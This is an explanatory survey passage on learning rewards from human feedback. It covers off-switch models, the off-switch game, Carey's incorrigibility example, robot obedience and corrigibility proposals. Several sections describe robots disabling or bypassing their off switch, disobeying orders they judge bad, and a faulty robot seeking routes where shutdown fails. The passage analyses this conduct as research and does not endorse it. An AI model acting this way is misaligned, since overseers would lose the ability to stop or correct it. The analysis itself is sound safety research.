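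In both models, the person compares futures. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead describe someone who loses patience with what the robot has already done. Each action has a shortfall $\Delta_r(s, a)$, the total reward the robot could still have earned from state $s$ minus the most it can earn after taking action $a$. The person keeps a running total $G$ of these shortfalls, which starts at 0 and in which older mistakes fade:

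$$G_\tau = \rho \, G_{\tau - 1} + \Delta_r(s_\tau, a_\tau)$$

The chance of a stop at step $\tau$, if none has happened before, grows with this total:

$$h(\tau) = 1 - e^{-\lambda G_\tau}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how unforgiving the person is, and $\rho$ measures how slowly they forget earlier mistakes. The learner calculates the probability that the person first stops the robot at step $\tau$ by multiplying $h(\tau)$ by the probability that they did not stop it at any earlier step.

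A small example shows how much these models can differ. A robot plans to cross a room in four steps, with the second on a rug and the third and fourth through a puddle. It could have gone around either without losing any reward. The person switches it off after the second step. The learner considers two equally likely explanations, that the person minds the puddle or that the person minds the rug. Each step on the thing they mind is worth −2, everything else is worth 0, and $\beta = 1$.

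| Model | What the person knows | What the person can do | Belief that they mind the puddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | The rest of the plan | Stop the robot now, or let it finish | 98% |
| Ghosal and colleagues | The whole plan, in advance | Stop the robot after any of the four steps | 83% |
| Baur and colleagues | What the robot has done, and how much better it could have done | Lose patience at any step | 0% |

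In the first row, someone who minds the rug would be unlikely to leave the robot parked on it for two more steps, because the total would then be −6 instead of −2. In the second row, nothing after the stop counts, so leaving the robot on the rug adds no penalty, but a person who minds the rug would probably have stopped it one step earlier. In the third row, a person who minds the puddle has no reason to stop the robot yet, because it can still turn away, so the learner is certain that the rug was the problem.

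The right model depends on what the person can see. Someone watching a screen that displays the planned route can stop the robot before it reaches the puddle, while a bystander without a screen has to guess the plan or react to mistakes. The third model also partly allows for slow reactions, since a mistake keeps raising the chance of a stop for a while. But this effect faded fast in Baur and colleagues' simulations, where, with $\rho = 0.1$, a mistake counted only a tenth as much one step later.

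The grounding must also suit the machine. A wheeled robot stays where it is when switched off, but a flying drone falls, so its owner may leave it on only to keep it from falling.

### When nobody presses the switch

Under the two-option model, leaving the robot on is as much a choice as switching it off. Suppose stopping is worth 0, the plan is worth either +4 or −4 to the person, and $\beta = 1$. A person who considers the switch leaves the robot on 98.2% of the time if the plan is good and 1.8% of the time if it is bad. Leaving the robot on is therefore evidence that the plan is good, with a likelihood ratio of 55 to 1.

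That holds only if the person was watching. Someone in another room has one option, which is to do nothing, just as the peanut shopper who notices one packet can buy only that one. If the person considers the switch with probability $a$, the probability of silence is

$$P(\text{silence} \mid r) = (1 - a) + a \, P(\text{do nothing} \mid r)$$

With $a = 0.2$, the probability of leaving the robot on is 99.6% for a good plan and 80.4% for a bad one, so the odds in favour of the good plan shrink to 1.24 to 1. If the person presses the switch, the odds that the plan was bad are still 55 to 1. Only someone who considered the switch can press it, so the factor of 0.2 multiplies the probability of a press under both plans and cancels.

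Silence over many runs is not necessarily strong evidence either. If the person watches a random fifth of the runs, ten silent runs favour the good plan by 8.6 to 1. If instead there is a 20% chance that they watched all ten runs and an 80% chance that they watched none, the odds are only about 1.2 to 1. A learner that assumes the person is always watching would compute odds of $e^{40}$ to 1 in both cases.

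In Baur and colleagues' model, $\lambda$ plays a similar part. If the shortfalls over a whole run add up to 4, the probability that nobody intervenes is $e^{-4\lambda}$, which is 1.8% for $\lambda = 1$ and 82% for $\lambda = 0.05$. The researchers tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong $\lambda$. Their simulated people were about a twentieth as ready to stop the robot as the learner assumed, so the learner treated their silence as stronger evidence of approval than it was. With stops as the only feedback, the average score fell from 84 to 29 in one grid world and from 90 to 20 in another, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best possible.

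A robot could look for signs that somebody is paying attention. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) notes that some researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean what a person implies by not responding, but its own method learns from facial reactions. A system that detects facial reactions with a camera can presumably also detect whether anyone is facing the robot, so the learner could estimate $a$ for each run.

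### Why a robot might leave its switch alone

The discussion so far has assumed that the off switch always works. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can disable its switch and must decide whether to let people use it. The robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person, and only the person knows $U$. The robot can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it act or switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's payoff.

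Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is +4 with probability 75% and −4 with probability 25%. Acting at once is worth $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 4 = 2$ on average. If the robot waits and the person decides rationally, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth $0.75 \times 4 = 3$. Waiting gains 1, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. In general, the gain from waiting is

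$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(U)\, U\right] - \max\left\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\right\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person lets the robot act. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that this gain is never negative if the person is rational. It is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The gain disappears if whatever switches the robot off has nothing to do with $U$, such as a lightning strike. It also shrinks when the person makes mistakes. With a Boltzmann-rational person in the example above, waiting beats acting only if $\beta$ is above about 0.27. Below that, the person would block so many good actions and allow so many bad ones that the robot does better by ignoring the person. The paper's example is a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

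For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \, P(\text{overruled})$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, so the first part is large when the robot is unsure and the person is discerning. The second part is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled its best guess at random. A robot that has learned a lot has a small $\sigma^2$ and may stop waiting for the person unless they are perfectly rational.

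Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robot's actions less valuable, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Inattention weakens the robot's incentive to wait but doesn't reverse it, provided that silence counts as permission and the delay does no harm. If the person in the example looks up only 20% of the time, waiting is worth $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2.2$, still more than the 2 from acting at once. But if the delay reduced the value to the person by more than 0.2, the robot would act at once.

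### A robot that is unsure about the wrong things

The argument assumes that the robot gives some probability to the person's true reward function. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed what can happen when it does not. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the name for games in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot doesn't know which of the two cases it is in, but it prefers the risky action in both, whatever the person tells it. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers the person's expected reward by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at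 most 1.9, so the expected reward is negative.

Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. A request to stop may change the robot's belief about which case it is in, but the robot expects to gain from continuing in either case. The robot that could not learn to keep a mug upright from pushes on its arm had a similar problem, because none of its candidate reward functions included what the person wanted.

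Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the robot to shut down on request. The person can now order the safe action and then a shutdown, which earns the person 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes even the working robot shut down instead of doing its job. Rewarding the robot for shutting down with exactly what it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if doing so slightly raises it.

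Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the same weakness with orders in place of a switch. If people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that always obeys, and once it has learned enough, it obeys only the best orders. This advantage depends on the robot's list of features. In simulations, robots that lacked features people cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still eventually did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and her co-authors therefore advise designers to include too many features if in doubt.

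They also propose a test for missing features. If a robot acts on the reward function most likely to have produced a person's first order, it will obey that order whenever at least one of its candidate reward functions makes the ordered action the best one. Frequent disobedience of first orders therefore suggests that a feature is missing. To check for this, the robot obeys every order during a trial period and works out whether it would have obeyed each one had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, it keeps obeying permanently. A trial period of ten orders protected robots with missing features without making the others perform worse. A wrong $\beta$ doesn't change the decisions of a robot that uses the most likely reward function, because the error only rescales its estimated reward. It can change a full Bayesian robot's decisions, because $\beta$ determines how much weight the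 evidence gets relative to the prior.

Carey replies that the test relies on other parts of the robot working. Suppose a bug makes the robot treat two actions as one, and the person always orders the better of the two. The robot predicts every order, passes the test, and carries out the worse action each time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. In the 2020 formalism, this is an error in the grounding function, because it maps two different options to the same action.

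Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, but Carey leaves open how to ensure this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward cannot guarantee all five of the standard requirements for a robot that accepts correction. It proposes a related approach, with several separate rewards in a strict order of priority. The safety rewards, which cover the off switch, rank above the task reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models a person who sends a shutdown command alongside their preferences, so the robot does not have to infer the command from those preferences.

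These proposals and the off-switch game protect against different failures. Inference helps a robot that is unsure about the right things, while a separate module protects against a robot that is confidently wrong. Carey's faulty robot violates the theorem's assumptions, so his objection does not refute the theorem, but it is a reason not to rely on the theorem as the only safeguard.

### When one side knows more

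In the off-switch game, the person knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a robot has obtained a program to delete some files. Only the person knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the robot knows whether the program is legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

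| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses because running an unknown program is worth −1 to them on average, and a person with version 2.0 agrees because it is worth 2 to them. The average payoff is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. A perfectly rational person and a robot that shares their goal therefore do best when the robot sometimes bypasses the switch.

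If the robot knows nothing that the person doesn't, it can always defer without loss. Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the person more information makes the robot defer less. In a variant with three operating systems, the robot asks about both kinds of code when the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person knows the full number, the best plan is to ask about one kind and run the other without asking. Letting the robot send the person a few messages can also make it defer less, but if it can tell them everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss. The analysis covers a single decision and assumes no penalty for asking.

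Reward inference can also go wrong in this example. When the robot always asks, a person with version 1.0 refuses legacy code that would have been worth +3 to them. A learner that wrongly assumes the person could see the code would conclude that they don't want it to run. The learner would make the same mistake with the evaluator who reads only an installation log.

A robot can also be impossible to correct without touching its switch. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from blocks. Shape A needs its next block at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone, so someone who wants A always places a block at the side, and someone who wants B does so half the time. If the robot's belief in A was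 $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

If the robot starts with a 30% belief in shape A, that belief rises to only 46%. The robot still considers B more likely, puts the next block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been even more confident in B, so the person has no move that gets them shape A.

The remedy is to treat the person's move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side suggests A. The same reasoning lets a robot understand "avoid the water" as more than permission to stand still. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of tasks, it identifies the person's goal in a single step. Other researchers have objected that such a robot may make mistakes if the person isn't trying to signal anything.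 Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it at least responds more readily to what people do.

The robot's knowledge of what the person has seen also matters for shutdown. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot that is unsure of the reward will shut down when asked. The person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown, and the robot must know what the person observed. In the file example, a robot that didn't know whether the person had seen the code couldn't tell whether they were refusing to run this particular program or any program they hadn't seen.

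## Learning from several kinds of feedback at once

Someone who demonstrated a task last week may push the robot's arm today and switch the robot off tomorrow. Jeon and colleagues treat all three as choices, so a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp\left(\beta_i \, r(\psi_i(c_i))\right)}{\sum_{c \in C_i} \exp\left(\beta_i \, r(\psi_i(c))\right)}$$

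Each piece of feedback $c_i$ has its own choice set $C_i$, grounding function $\psi_i$ and rationality coefficient $\beta_i$.

Suppose the person who spills 75% of the coffee with a joystick also watches two paths planned by the robot, and picks the one that keeps the cup level over the one that spills half the coffee. With $\beta = 5$, this comparison multiplies the odds that they want the cup upright by $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

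| Options that the learner assumes for a demonstration | Belief in "upright" after one demonstration | After one demonstration and the comparison | After three demonstrations and the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spilling 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Spilling 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% | 8% | 50% | 0.7% |

The two kinds of feedback support each other when the learner assumes the correct choice set. If it assumes the wrong one, the comparison exactly cancels the first demonstration, and two more demonstrations then outweigh the comparison.

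Multiplying the likelihoods of the pieces of feedback is valid only if the pieces are independent once the reward function is known. Someone who knew what the person wanted would then learn nothing from one demonstration about how the next will go. Demonstrations aren't independent in this way if the learner doesn't know what the joystick allows, because the same joystick limits all of them. A learner that counts three demonstrations as three separate pieces of evidence therefore counts the same error three times.

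*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) considers how to combine two learned reward functions that conflict. It argues that when the model behind either source is wrong, the learner should consider a broader range of reward functions instead of multiplying the probabilities each source assigns. In a toy environment, the proposed method balanced caution and usefulness well, although every method compared traded some of one for the other.

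When the models are right, a second source of feedback helps if it settles questions that the first leaves open. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces the remaining ambiguity whenever neither source already settles everything the other does.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the benefit of combining feedback with a robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a table and a person. They start with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A hand-written reward function works in two training environments, but many candidates that fit it behave badly in two others. An improved path rules out candidates that sacrifice too much efficiency to stay near the table. After one more comparison, every remaining candidate produces the right path in all four environments.

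### Pressing the switch when a push was possible

Independence also fails when people can choose which kind of feedback to give. If someone could have pushed the robot onto a better path but switched it off instead, the unused push is evidence too. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between feedback types a meta-choice, and model it with the Boltzmann rule:

$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_0 \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(C_i)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_0 \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi_0(C_j)}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

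The options are now whole choice sets, one for each type of feedback. The grounding function $\psi_0$ maps a type to the trajectories that the person would probably bring about by using it, given what they want. The coefficient $\beta_0$ measures how reliably they pick the more useful type. The probability of a particular piece of feedback $c^*$ of type $i$ is then the product of the two stages:

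$$P(c^* \mid r) = P(C_i \mid r) \, P(c^* \mid r, C_i)$$

In one example, a robot is about to cross lava on its way to a goal. A person can switch it off or push it onto a path around the lava that still reaches the goal. The person dislikes lava, but the learner doesn't know whether they care about the goal.

| What happens | Reward if they care about the goal | Reward if they don't |
|---|---|---|
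| The robot continues through the lava to the goal | −2 | −4 |
| The person switches it off before the lava | 0 | 0 |
| The person pushes it round the lava to the goal | 2 | 0 |

The person switches the robot off. A learner that considers only the switch compares stopping the robot with letting it continue. Almost everyone would want to stop it, so the learner's belief that the person cares about the goal hardly changes, from 50% to 47% with $\beta = 1$. A learner that also considers the push, with $\beta_0 = 1$, expects someone who cares about the goal to choose the switch over the push only 10% of the time, compared with 48% for someone who doesn't care, so its belief falls to 15%.

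Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated lava grid, where people could correct the robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava. When the person switched the robot off instead, the learner that took account of the unused corrections became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, a correction was the better choice, and the learner inferred from the unused switch that reaching the goal mattered. The learner that modelled the meta-choice had lower regret in new environments, and its advantage grew with $\beta_0$. When the simulated people picked a feedback type at random, the two learners did equally well if the one modelling the meta-choice knew that $\beta_0$ was 0.

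### When the push was never possible

A learner usually does not know $\beta_0$, so Jeon and colleagues also tested wrong values between 0 and 10, averaging over 50 random reward functions. If people chose feedback types with some care, a wrong value barely distorted the learner's belief. But if they chose at random and the learner assumed they had reasons for their choices, its belief was far off and its regret was high. They recommend dropping that assumption for people who seem poor at choosing between types.

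The choice of type might also carry no information for a more ordinary reason, which is that only one type was available. The person in the lava example may have been across the room with a remote control, too far away to push. They would then have used the switch whether or not they cared about the goal. The correct belief is 47%, but a learner that assumes the person could have pushed arrives at 15%. If this happens three times, the correct belief is 42% and the learner's is 0.6%.

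This is also choice set misspecification, because the learner has the wrong set of feedback types the person could give, even if it has the right options within each type. Someone who cares about the goal would prefer the imaginary push to anything they could really do, just as the person with the joystick would have preferred the level cup.

Effort has a similar effect. A person may press a button because pushing a heavy robot arm is hard work, and Jeon and colleagues suggest including that effort in the model. They also limit meta-choice to feedback that people give on purpose, since someone who leaves a vase standing isn't choosing to do that instead of pressing a switch.

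### Choosing what to ask for

If the robot picks the type of feedback, the person makes no meta-choice, and the robot can ask for whatever it expects to be most informative. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the type $i$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{r, c_i}\left[\log \frac{p(c_i \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} p(c_i \mid r') \, b(r')}\right]$$

where $b$ is the learner's current belief. The fraction compares how probable an answer is under one reward function with how probable it is on average. A question on which all the plausible reward functions predict the same answer scores zero.

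They tried a version of this in eight colourful 25-by-25 grids, four for training and four for testing, with 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations were best early on, when the learner knew little, but soon added almost nothing. Comparisons were slower but eventually narrowed down the reward further. A learner that could ask for both did better than one with demonstrations alone and needed fewer questions than one with comparisons alone. This agrees with Larian and colleagues' results for scarce and unlimited feedback. Other researchers had already used demonstrations first and comparisons later as a rule of thumb.

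But the simulated people in those grids never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues let them make some, with the same $\beta$ for every type of feedback, and found that comparisons were more informative from the start when $\beta$ was low.

This is surprising, because a demonstration is a choice among far more options. But when people choose carelessly, they may often pick options that reveal little about what they want. Suppose a person can demonstrate ten paths. One avoids lava and is worth 1 to someone who hates it, one crosses lava and is worth −1, and the other eight are worth 0. For someone who loves lava, the signs are reversed. If the person chooses carelessly, with $\beta = 0.5$, 78% of demonstrations follow one of the eight uninformative paths. If they choose more carefully, with $\beta = 5$, only 5% do. A comparison between the two informative paths avoids uninformative choices,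 because the person has to pick one of those two.

Comparisons have a different weakness, because the robot has to choose what to ask about. If any of ten features might matter, a comparison that varies one of them will usually vary one the person doesn't care about, while a careful demonstration can show at once which feature matters. In Ghosal and colleagues' toy example, these two effects balanced at a $\beta$ of about 1.

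The best type of feedback may also change during a session. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people get tired, which might make it worthwhile to switch types. Choosing comparisons more carefully can also help. In simulations with few questions, the targeted questions of Merker and colleagues beat standard ones by up to 30.8%.

### The cost of misjudging how careful people are

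All these calculations need a value for $\beta$, and researchers have often set it to 1 for every type of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared this default with a value fitted to each type. They gave simulated people four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback for each, and chose the $\beta$ that made the feedback most probable. The learner then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback, in 10-by-10 grids with four colours.

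The fitted value gave much lower regret than the default when people were much noisier than the default assumed, and did about as well as knowing the true $\beta$. Regret hardly changed when people were more careful than the default assumed, so overestimating $\beta$ was worse than underestimating it.

A learner that assumes a high $\beta$ treats mistakes as strong evidence. If someone picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1, a learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ counts the choice as evidence of 2.7 to 1 for the opposite preference, while one that assumes $\beta = 5$ counts it as 148 to 1.

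Ghosal and colleagues also give a proof that if people never make mistakes, the true reward function is among the most probable ones for any $\beta$, but the proof does not account for the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. Suppose a person chooses between two options, and the chosen one is better by 1 under the true reward function and by 3 under another. With $\beta = 1$, the choice has a probability of 73% under the true function and 95% under the other, so it is stronger evidence for the other function. The same option is best under both functions here, but that might not be so for other choices. The argument for underestimating $\beta$ therefore depends on the simulations, and even there, a low $\beta$ increased the error in the reward weights, though not the regret.

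Underestimating $\beta$ also does more harm when the robot uses it to decide what to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable in comparisons ($\beta = 10$) and almost random in demonstrations ($\beta = 0.1$). A robot that assumed $\beta = 1$ for both undervalued the comparisons and chose worse questions.

Seven people, aged 21 to 58, then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstrations difficult by having people steer a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if they pressed nothing. People had unlimited time for comparisons. The researchers fitted $\beta$ on four reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth, which gave 35 trials.

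Fitting $\beta$ significantly improved results for demonstrations ($p = 0.02$) but not for comparisons ($p = 0.34$), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The difference was clearest when the robot chose between the two types of feedback ($p = 0.0001$). The sample was small, and participants worked towards rewards that the researchers had shown them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to adopt a known goal for calibration may be difficult in other settings.

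### What a lower β can't repair

A wrong choice set can make a sensible person look careless, and lowering $\beta$ partly compensates for this. In the coffee example, a learner that wrongly assumes the person could have kept the cup level assigns "upright" a probability of 8% when $\beta = 5$ and 38% when $\beta = 1$. If the learner lowers $\beta$ to 1 only for demonstrations and keeps it at 5 for comparisons, one demonstration and one comparison together give "upright" a probability of 88%, instead of 50% with $\beta = 5$ for both.

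But a lower $\beta$ weakens the evidence from the demonstrations without changing its direction. With $\beta = 1$, five demonstrations are enough to cancel the comparison again.

Calibration would detect the problem if it used the same task. The person would still spill 75% when told to keep the cup level, which is worse than picking at random from the five options. A method restricted to positive $\beta$ would push the estimate towards zero, and the learner would rightly ignore the demonstrations. But calibrating on a task that the joystick handles well would give a high $\beta$, which the learner would use to interpret the coffee demonstrations.

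Ghosal and colleagues likewise found that a fitted $\beta$ can compensate for some biases but not others. They simulated shortsighted people, people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of a path, and optimists who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting $\beta$ helped with the first two biases. For simulated people with both, average regret was 0.37 with the default $\beta$, 0.11 with the fitted value and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases, where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random. Fitting did not help with optimism. The best $\beta$ for an optimist differed between reward functions, so a value measured on one task did not carry over to the next.

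A lower $\beta$ can therefore compensate for a wrongly assumed choice set when the errors vary, for example when many people each overlook a different route, but not when everyone lacks the same option.

### Systems that combine several types

Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, including running robots and highway driving. Four were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar situations, and comparisons between two such groups. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. The two descriptive kinds generally did best and were the least sensitive to noise, but they are hard to collect from real people.

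To learn from demonstrations, Metz and colleagues had to choose which alternatives to compare each one with. They taught the learner that each demonstration was better than random behaviour, which worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. Random behaviour is a safe alternative because it is rarely better than what a person demonstrates. LEOPARD uses the robot's own attempts as alternatives, which is no longer safe once the robot improves, because its attempts may then be better than the demonstrations.

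One study combined feedback types by training a separate reward model for each and averaging the models' scores. In one running task, this did as well as the best single type. In a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes did worse.

Averaging does not follow the product rule, and separately trained models may use different scales. Baur and colleagues instead train one reward model on all the feedback, adding up the logarithms of the probabilities, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each type should count. Their system, MAVRL, learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. With all four, it scored 100 and 95 in two grid worlds, where averaging separate models scored 55 and 47. (A score of 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about the best possible.)

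Using more types of feedback did not always help. On a lunar-landing task, demonstrations alone scored 116, while all four types together scored 94. In most of the tests, adding a type also increased the total amount of feedback. When the researchers held that amount fixed, one informative type often beat a mixture in the grid worlds, but combinations matched or beat the best single type in the other tasks.

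Baur and colleagues also gave MAVRL a wrong model of one feedback type at a time. The table shows how much of its usual score MAVRL kept in two grid worlds, one with a cliff and one with rare rewards.

| Feedback that the learner misjudged | Using only that type: cliff / rare rewards | Using all four types: cliff / rare rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% / 25% | 90% / 90% |
| Ratings | 72% / 51% | 100% / 100% |
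| Stops | 35% / 22% | 100% / 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% / 10% | 38% / 50% |
| All four | – | 43% / 50% |

When the learner used all four types of feedback, it kept at least 90% of its score unless the type it misjudged was demonstrations. It had only one demonstration in these grids, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. That one demonstration probably mattered so much because the model treats each of its steps as a separate choice. The learner assumed a $\beta$ of 10 when the true value was 0.1, so it treated a long series of nearly random moves as deliberate.

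These tests changed how noisy the simulated people were or how readily they intervened, but not what options they had. The misjudged comparisons, for example, were close to coin flips, so their errors tend to cancel out, unlike the errors in three demonstrations with the same joystick. The 90% figures therefore don't show that other feedback would compensate for a wrong choice set. All the feedback was also simulated.

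### Teaching in more than one place

Adding another type of feedback may not help if no choice in the environment depends on the preference being learned. If no route in a room leads near lava, neither demonstrations nor comparisons there can show how much the person dislikes it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* suggests that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within one environment, and recommends using several environments.

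Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave uncertainty about the reward that a second environment would resolve. Their algorithm first picks the environments that together reveal the most about the reward, then picks the most useful feedback within them. They generated 50 layouts in each of two simulated worlds and held out ten for testing. In a plain grid world, rewards learned this way produced no regret in the unseen layouts, whatever the type of feedback. In a lava world, regret was close to zero. Feedback drawn at random from the training layouts led to more regret in both worlds for the same number of questions.

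The layout also affected which feedback was useful. With random teaching in the lava world, stops did better than comparisons because people stopped the robot just before it entered lava, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they crossed.

The algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward function and never makes mistakes, so it describes how an expert could teach, not how a robot should question an ordinary user. But changing the environment could also help when the choice set is unknown. If a person spills coffee with one joystick but not with another, that shows the first joystick was the problem.

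### More than a new description?

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the 2020 paper, doubted at first that the formalism added anything. In the published reviews, one compared the best formalisms to a periodic table, whose layout shows what is missing, and found that this one revealed no new method. Another asked what new things researchers could do with it, and suspected that separate methods existed because each needed its own efficient representation. A third said the paper did not consider how much effort each type of feedback requires from people.

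Jeon and colleagues responded with new experiments and analyses, which persuaded the reviewer who had asked for a new method to recommend acceptance. NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020) concludes that the formalism improves understanding of how feedback types compare, and that meta-choice is a new and useful idea.

The objection about efficiency was partly right. Baur and colleagues note that the formalism doesn't by itself provide a practical way to learn from many types of feedback at once, and MAVRL needed further approximations to do so. But describing all the types in the same terms made it possible to ask which is most informative, and to see that a type the person didn't use is an option they passed over. One reviewer proposed testing whether real people choose between a push and a switch as the two-stage formula predicts, but the paper's experiments on meta-choice used only simulated people.
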